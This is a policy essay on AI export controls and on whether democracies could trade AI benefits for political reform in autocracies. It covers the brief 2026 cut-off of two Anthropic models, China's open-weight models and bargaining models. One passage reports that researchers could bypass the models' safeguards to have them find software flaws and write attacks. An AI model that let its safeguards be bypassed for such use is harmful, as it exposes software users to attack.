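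Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should run the programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If a buyer could have got the same package from the same companies without Washington's help, the government has added little that it could later trade for political concessions. Faster licences and public finance are worth something to a poor country, but much less than the AI itself.

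### Two models withdrawn

For two weeks in June 2026, the United States cut off all foreign access to two of the most capable AI models in the world. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which the government did not publish, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Just Security reported that the order covered "any non-U.S. national", which included users in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

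The concern was cybersecurity. Another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Without those safeguards, a user could have the models search for unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. The June letter treated remote use of a model as something the department could license. Mayer Brown also notes that one provision cited in the letter deals with military intelligence services in specific countries, such as China and Russia, and that nobody had used it before to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. In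 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations and their foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, and by 1 July both models were available again to their previous customers. Anthropic had promised to give federal agencies its most advanced models for testing before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests.

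These were conditions on an American company. No foreign government had caused the cut-off, and none could have ended it by changing its conduct, so the order was not an example of conditionality. A French hospital and a Chinese ministry were in the same position. The order did show how fast a US administration can withdraw access to a model that runs on American computers.

### What China offers

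Chinese companies have released many of their best models as open weights. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, and Alibaba has published a long series of models called Qwen. A ministry in Nairobi or Tbilisi can download one of these models, run it on its own machines and adapt it to local languages without Beijing's approval, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off.

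The licences contain no political conditions, although Chinese politics has affected the models. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and R1 as released avoided questions about the Tiananmen killings. Users can partly undo this by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

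Open-weight models do not replace everything the United States can offer. Running a large model for millions of people takes many advanced chips, and Chinese chipmakers have far fewer to export than Nvidia does. American companies also publish open-weight models, as OpenAI did in August 2025, so a government that rejects Washington's terms can choose from American as well as Chinese models. Conditions on access give the United States the most leverage where its closed systems are clearly better than anything a government can download.

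China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang called for the organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where his government also published a plan for AI governance that stressed open-source technology, help for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation that autumn at a summit of Pacific countries in South Korea.

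Respect for sovereignty here means that members would not judge one another's political systems. An autocrat could join without freeing prisoners or strengthening courts, so the proposal is nearly the reverse of Amodei's 2026 coalition. Chinese leaders have long presented their foreign aid in the same way, as free of political conditions. In practice they set one foreign-policy condition, that partners not recognise Taiwan as a separate state.

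## Whether a rival government could believe and accept an AI offer

A ruler who can download a good Chinese model without freeing any prisoners will compare any offer from a coalition of democracies with that alternative. In the formula used for the EU's bargains, a ruler gains by complying if (p − q) × B is greater than C, where B is the reward, p and q are the ruler's chances of getting it with and without complying, and C is the adoption cost.

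Suppose, with invented numbers, that two autocrats and an elected leader each value a full AI offer at 200, ten times the reward for which the autocrat in the earlier example would issue exit visas. The autocrats value office at 500 and the elected leader values it at 100. C is the value of office multiplied by r, the added risk of losing it. A ruler who loses office cannot collect the reward, so his chance of enjoying it after complying is p × (1 − r).

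The milder demand in the table, that independent judges control how the police use AI, is close to the safeguards in Amodei's 2026 coalition proposal. The harder demand is competitive elections.

| Ruler and demand | r | p | q | Gain from the offer | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major rival, elections | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −10 | 150 | Refuses |
| Major rival, judicial control | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 25 | Refuses |
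| Middle-sized autocracy, elections | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 38 | 150 | Refuses |
| Middle-sized autocracy, judicial control | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 73 | 25 | Complies |
| Elected government, judicial control | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 97 | 2 | Complies |

The major rival has its own AI companies, so its ruler expects much of the benefit even if he refuses the offer. He also has more reason to doubt that the leading state will deliver, because it sees his country as a military threat. He has a 35% chance of getting the prize if he holds elections and a 40% chance if he refuses, so a bigger prize makes the offer worse for him. If the prize is worth 2,000, holding elections would leave him 100 worse off on average, before counting the risk of losing office.

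The size of the prize starts to matter once the rival has no good substitute for it. If q fell to 0.1, the same ruler would hold elections for any prize above 600, while the autocrat of the middle-sized state would need about 790. The elected government complies easily, but it might well have passed the same law without an offer.

### What the giver could safely hand over

A rival government could gain a great deal economically from shared AI benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats his suggestion that AI might sustain economic growth of 10–20% a year. An economy growing at 15% a year quadruples in a decade, while one growing at 5% expands by about 63%. A country that missed out on AI-driven growth and grew at 5% instead of 15% would therefore end the decade with an economy roughly 40% as large as it could have been.

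Growth on that scale would come from running AI throughout a country's factories and laboratories. That takes vast numbers of chips, and supplying them would be power sharing. Amodei argues in the same essay that nobody should sell the Chinese Communist Party chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His later coalition would share chips with countries that met its standards, but a rival halfway through its reforms would be a hard case, because the old security services could end up using chips delivered before the first free election.

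Medicines, money and monitored access for hospitals or schools are safer, but they can still strengthen a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that research done with AI can produce technology with military uses even if the AI itself stays under control. Access to a model also gives away some of its abilities, because engineers can train a new model on its answers, a practice called distillation. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memorandum in April 2026 accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models through proxy accounts.

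A safe package is therefore worth much less than the headline figure. If it were worth 50 to the middle-sized autocrat in the table, his gain from accepting judicial control would drop from 73 to 18. That is less than his adoption cost of 25, so he would refuse.

### Whether anyone would withhold a medicine

Amodei expects biomedicine to bring AI's biggest humanitarian benefits. Medicines are among the safest benefits to share with a rival, but they would be very hard to withhold. Suppose an American company had a drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease. Officials in Washington would have to explain why Chinese patients should go without it because their government controls the courts. The company would want to sell the drug and would lobby as Boeing did over China's tariffs. Since 2000, American law has required a president to get Congress's approval for most new unilateral sanctions on medicine.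 A country that withheld a vaccine for an infectious disease would also endanger its own population.

Refusing to sell a drug to a rival country might not keep it out. Patents disclose the composition of new medicines, and chemists can usually work out the structure of a simple drug from a sample. China and India have the factories to make copies. Cell therapies and other complex treatments are much harder to reproduce, so a threat to withhold them would be more credible.

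Patell and Guest suggest that if the United States used AI to eradicate diseases, its rivals would benefit too and might feel less threatened by American progress. That works only if the benefit is open to everyone, so the same cure could not also be a reward for political reform.

AI services are easier to withhold than medicines, but also easier to replace. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, estimates in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening export controls. He reports that the Chinese models launched in early 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price. He also cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggesting that Chinese companies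 had not yet bought any H200 chips because Beijing required them to get approval first. China was holding back even though the chips came with no demand for political reform.

Graylin concludes that denying China technology speeds up its search for substitutes and leaves Washington with less leverage in later negotiations. His figures mostly compare published models, so they are a weaker guide to who can run millions of copies at once, where a shortage of chips matters more. The gap between American and Chinese AI could also widen, because, as Patell and Guest note, a small lead may compound if AI does more of the work of improving AI. A wider gap would make the offer much more attractive, but a rival that expected it would have a strong reason to build its own systems first.

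### Repression against growth

Amodei fears that AI will let autocrats stop depending on soldiers and police officers, some of whom refuse orders. Software could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, and armed drones could follow the people on the list.

This raises the adoption cost, because r measures how much more dangerous reform is than refusal. Suppose an autocrat has a 10% chance of losing power over the next decade if he refuses to hold elections, and a 40% chance if he agrees. Then r is 30 points, as in the table. If AI surveillance cuts the risk from refusing to 2%, r rises to 38 points and C rises from 150 to 190. He would also expect to rule for longer, so office would be worth more to him.

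Automation could weaken the public's other means of pressure. A government whose factories ran largely without workers would have less to fear from strikes like Poland's in 1988. Amodei similarly thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population. We can only forecast how far this will go, and surveillance systems still need engineers and guards, who can disobey.

A ruler who refuses may also leave the country dangerously far behind. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But the economic loss depends heavily on how fast the country could grow alone. If a major rival could grow by 12% a year with its own AI and 15% with the coalition's, refusing would leave its economy about 23% smaller after ten years than accepting would. Many autocrats would accept that loss to stay in power. A country that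 could grow by only 5% alone, instead of 15% with the coalition's AI, would end up about 60% smaller, and its generals and business families would share the loss without the benefits of being the ruler.

A giver could also try to lower C. If a defeated ruler could count on keeping his freedom and fortune, losing office might cost him 200 instead of 500, and elections would cost him 60 instead of 150. The middle-sized autocrat would then comply if p rose to 0.9. But he would have to trust the promise of immunity as well as the promise of AI. Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 with legal protection at home, but British police arrested him in London eight years later on a Spanish judge's warrant.

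### A promise from a state that nobody can punish

Governments keep most promises to each other partly because breaking them has consequences. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise never to use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy another country's sovereignty. A state with such an advantage could get its way in every field and keep doing so. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but a rival might fear it enough to start a war.

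A power shift makes promises hard to believe because penalties that matter to a state today may mean nothing to it once it leads. In one model of this problem, the leading state gains V by dominating its rival and incurs a penalty m for breaking its word. If V is 100 and m is 30, an aggressive leader gains 70 overall by breaking its word. It keeps its word only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Spending heavily beforehand to prove good intentions does not help, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid a war and then dominate its rival anyway.

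They also describe a type shift, in which the leader's aims change. Voters may choose a different government, or officials may grow more ambitious once they have the power to do as they like. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A ruler who had liberalized to please a democracy might then depend on a government that was no longer democratic.

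A promise to share benefits is easier to keep than a promise of military restraint. A country whose economy quadrupled in a decade could send medicines abroad at little cost, and would gain little by stopping. The recipient government has more reason to fear new demands than a cutoff. Once it has given up competing in AI, it has nothing left to bargain with if the giver asks for further reforms.

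Amodei's writing would add to that fear. In the January essay he supports helping democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considers the view that autocracy may become a form of government people can no longer accept. He does not speak for any government, but if a coalition held those views, a ruler who accepted its demand for judicial control of police AI could reasonably expect a demand for elections to follow. In the table, the middle-sized autocrat gains 48 by accepting judicial control. If he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it will eventually lead to elections he would otherwise have avoided, his expected loss of 50 exceeds that gain, and he refuses.

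Timing makes this problem worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pact to restrain AI development lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If a country that cheats needs a year's lead to win, and the other can detect the cheating and respond within six months, both can safely keep their word. The paper applies this test to a plan under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause development from 2035 to 2040.

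This protection would be gone by the time of Aschenbrenner's offer, because he wants to wait until the United States is clearly going to win. Its rivals would then be least able to enforce a deal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait that long, and criticise him for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war.

Recent American policy gives recipients more ordinary reasons to doubt an offer, including the reversals over Nvidia's chips and the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models. A hospital network that relied on a model running on American servers would have to plan for another cut-off.

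Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they relax their assumptions. A rival that doubts a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up within a few years, needs only enough reassurance to get through those years. Such short-term reassurance may prevent a war, but an autocrat who holds free elections needs a promise that will outlast his time in office.

### What the remedies give up

Staged exchange, as in Poland, lets each side test the other with small steps. AI suits this approach well in one respect, because a company can expand or reduce access every month. But each step in Poland left the two governments about as strong as before, whereas the country leading in AI could gain a great deal of power between stages. A rival ruler who expects that country to become impossible to punish after two stages will plan to stop there. The leading country would get some prisoner releases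 and perhaps new privacy rules, but not the legal opposition party it had planned to ask for in the last stage.

In an escrow arrangement, the giver deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. They see serious problems with this. A deposit that Washington will eventually get back protects the rival only until it is returned. An amount that looks huge today may be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and a state strong enough to crush its rival might recover the chips by force. Escrow also requires the giver to let a foreign government hold power over part of its AI industry.

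An automatic penalty takes effect without anyone having to decide on punishment. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But this mechanism was aimed at Iran, and the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. To reassure a recipient of AI benefits, the giver would have to accept an automatic penalty on itself, and a false alarm could then do great damage.

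An international body, rather than a single government, could deliver the AI benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for an American-led partnership to share a model. It could run the model centrally and give users abroad access, or transfer it to a licensed organisation in each participating country. The transfer protects users from Washington suddenly cutting off access, but the local government could seize the model.

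The chips could limit what any one government does with them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could require several states' approval before a large training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using such devices to assure governments that AI development will not upset the balance of power. Patell and Guest warn that the technology may take several years to develop. The United States would also have to give other governments a say in its most important industry.

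An international body has a further weakness in a bargain about liberalization. An autocrat will trust it more to keep its promise if his own government and others like it help to run it, but those governments are unlikely to vote to withhold AI because a member has jailed an opposition leader.

The simplest remedy is irrevocable transfer, by publishing a model's parameters or delivering chips. The recipient no longer has to trust the giver, but the giver can no longer punish a relapse and may have armed a rival. The giver could reduce both dangers by transferring an older model each year, since models go out of date quickly and the recipient would still want the next one. This is a form of staged exchange in which the recipient keeps what it has already earned. It works only if the recipient cannot download an equally good model elsewhere.

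### Checking that a country has liberalized

Most proposals for AI treaties rely on something inspectors can measure. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that most of the proposals they reviewed would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Governments have some chance of detecting large training runs because these need many chips from a small number of suppliers.

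Liberalization has no single unit of measurement, but inspectors can count released prisoners, registered parties and unblocked websites, watch an election, and record how often courts rule against the government. The EU's candidates agreed to let officials examine their laws, but a major power would be much less willing to open its ministries to a coalition that included its military rivals.

Limits on AI repression would be harder still to verify. Inspectors would have to show that no secret system existed, and the police could copy banned software to another data centre before the inspectors arrived. Testing the systems that a government disclosed would not prove compliance either. Scholefield and colleagues report that evaluators cannot yet certify a model as safe, partly because small changes in wording can alter the results. Inspectors would have similar trouble establishing whether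 a police system would ever be used to track dissidents, because that depends on what its operators ask it to do.

Elections might also become weaker evidence of real political competition. Amodei worries that AI models could shape people's opinions after years of interaction with them. A ruling party with such models could count the votes honestly and still win every election. The clearest proof that elections are competitive is a ruling party losing and leaving office, which is the outcome the ruler wants to avoid.

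A government could reverse its reforms after receiving the benefits, as Hungary's did after joining the EU. AI might make this easier, because closing a parliament has usually required the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, whereas an automated security force might need only a few operators. The coalition could respond by cutting off access to its AI, but hospitals and schools might depend on it by then, and patients would suffer before the ruler did. A new government that owed its position to free elections would have its own reasons to preserve them. It is therefore safest to deliver the benefits after power has changed hands, but that is too late to persuade the old ruler.

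### Corr's case for the offer

The political analyst Anders Corr makes the most optimistic argument for Amodei's original plan in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025). His bargain has two stages. Democracies would first offer China civilian goods and services improved by AI if Beijing ended its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. People would then use AI to get around censorship, learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr adds that if the benefits were large enough, democracies could ask for reform directly, and autocrats might lift censorship themselves to get them.

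His case depends on the democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and on that AI being extraordinarily capable. He imagines a system that has a million times more knowledge than science has produced so far. If he is right on both points, earlier cases are a poor guide. The Soviet Union could do without lower American tariffs, and Cambodia could find other buyers for its exports, but no ruler has ever had to choose between censorship and cures for most of the diseases that kill his people, including those likely to kill him.

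A coalition that kept its lead in AI would also have something new and better to offer or withhold every few months, whereas the EU can grant membership only once. And the offer might persuade people other than the ruler. In Slovakia, the prospect of EU membership mattered most to politicians who wanted to replace Mečiar. A Chinese official hoping to lead the party might see the AI boom as a reason to promise change, although he could not campaign on it openly.

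The two stages work against each other, however. Corr has published a plan in which China accepts AI in return for peace, and AI then helps its citizens remove the censorship that protects the party. A ruler who reads it will treat the first stage as a step towards the second. He may prefer to buy only products his censors can inspect, or to do without AI. The claim that a large enough prize changes everything also assumes he believes he will get it. In the table, increasing B gave the major rival no more reason to reform until reforming made him more likely to get the prize.

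A ruler could get some of the benefits without making the concession. If he wants a new cancer drug for himself, he can send someone abroad to buy it. His subjects cannot, but their suffering gives him less reason to concede than his own would, especially if surveillance makes protest rare.

### Tegmark, Ryan and the replies from China

In *The Hopium Wars*, which rejects the entente, Tegmark calls the race that would have to come before any offer a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he expects both sides to lose this one if either builds AI that matches human abilities before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks such AI will probably arrive before the means to control it.

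He proposes that each country adopt safety standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but they could not sell more general systems until they showed that those systems were controllable. The United States and China could then press other countries to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. It also reports the usual objection that China would keep developing it. The American Enterprise Institute made this objection and pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

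Much of Tegmark's case against the coalition's strategy depends on his claim that the coalition could not control the AI it built. If he is right, nobody could safely share that AI. His alternative does not demand liberalization, which makes it easier for Beijing to accept but would leave Chinese censorship as it is. Many of the controllable tools he wants to encourage would also be useful to secret police.

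In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects to Amodei's approach to governing AI. He argues that a closed group cannot inspect the places where much of the danger lies, and that outsiders will not respect rules they did not help write. He points out that the nuclear treaty and its inspectors covered rivals as well as friends. He concedes that verification can fail, as it did in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons after a decade of work.

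His argument is strong for safety rules, because a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike. It is weaker as an objection to political conditions, which are meant to exclude some governments until they change. But the aims of safety and political reform conflict. The nuclear treaty attracted dictatorships partly because it set no conditions on their domestic politics. A coalition that demands independent courts will have fewer members, and therefore less access to the laboratories and data centres it wants to inspect.

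Chinese scholars have questioned the coalition's motives. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, interprets Amodei's June essay as an attempt to strengthen Anthropic's market position and repair its relations with the Trump administration. Yao and Guo note that his ban on fully autonomous weapons would apply only at home, and they see the withdrawal of Anthropic's models the day after the essay appeared as proof that aligning with the state gives a company little protection. They do not discuss whether China might accept the coalition's terms. Some American specialists are also critical. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as beyond question.

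The Chinese government presents its own offer as the fairer one. *ai for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, an official statement published by East View Press, warns against AI becoming "a game of the rich countries". It cites a 2024 resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. A middle-sized autocracy can point to China's offer when it bargains with Washington, even if China delivers only modest help.

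Warnings about AI's dangers have had a better reception in China than the coalition has. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential WeChat account summarised Amodei's January essay the day after he published it, earnestly and on its own terms. Such interest among technology readers suggests that Chinese and American negotiators could more easily begin with the risk of losing control of AI than with elections, though it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.
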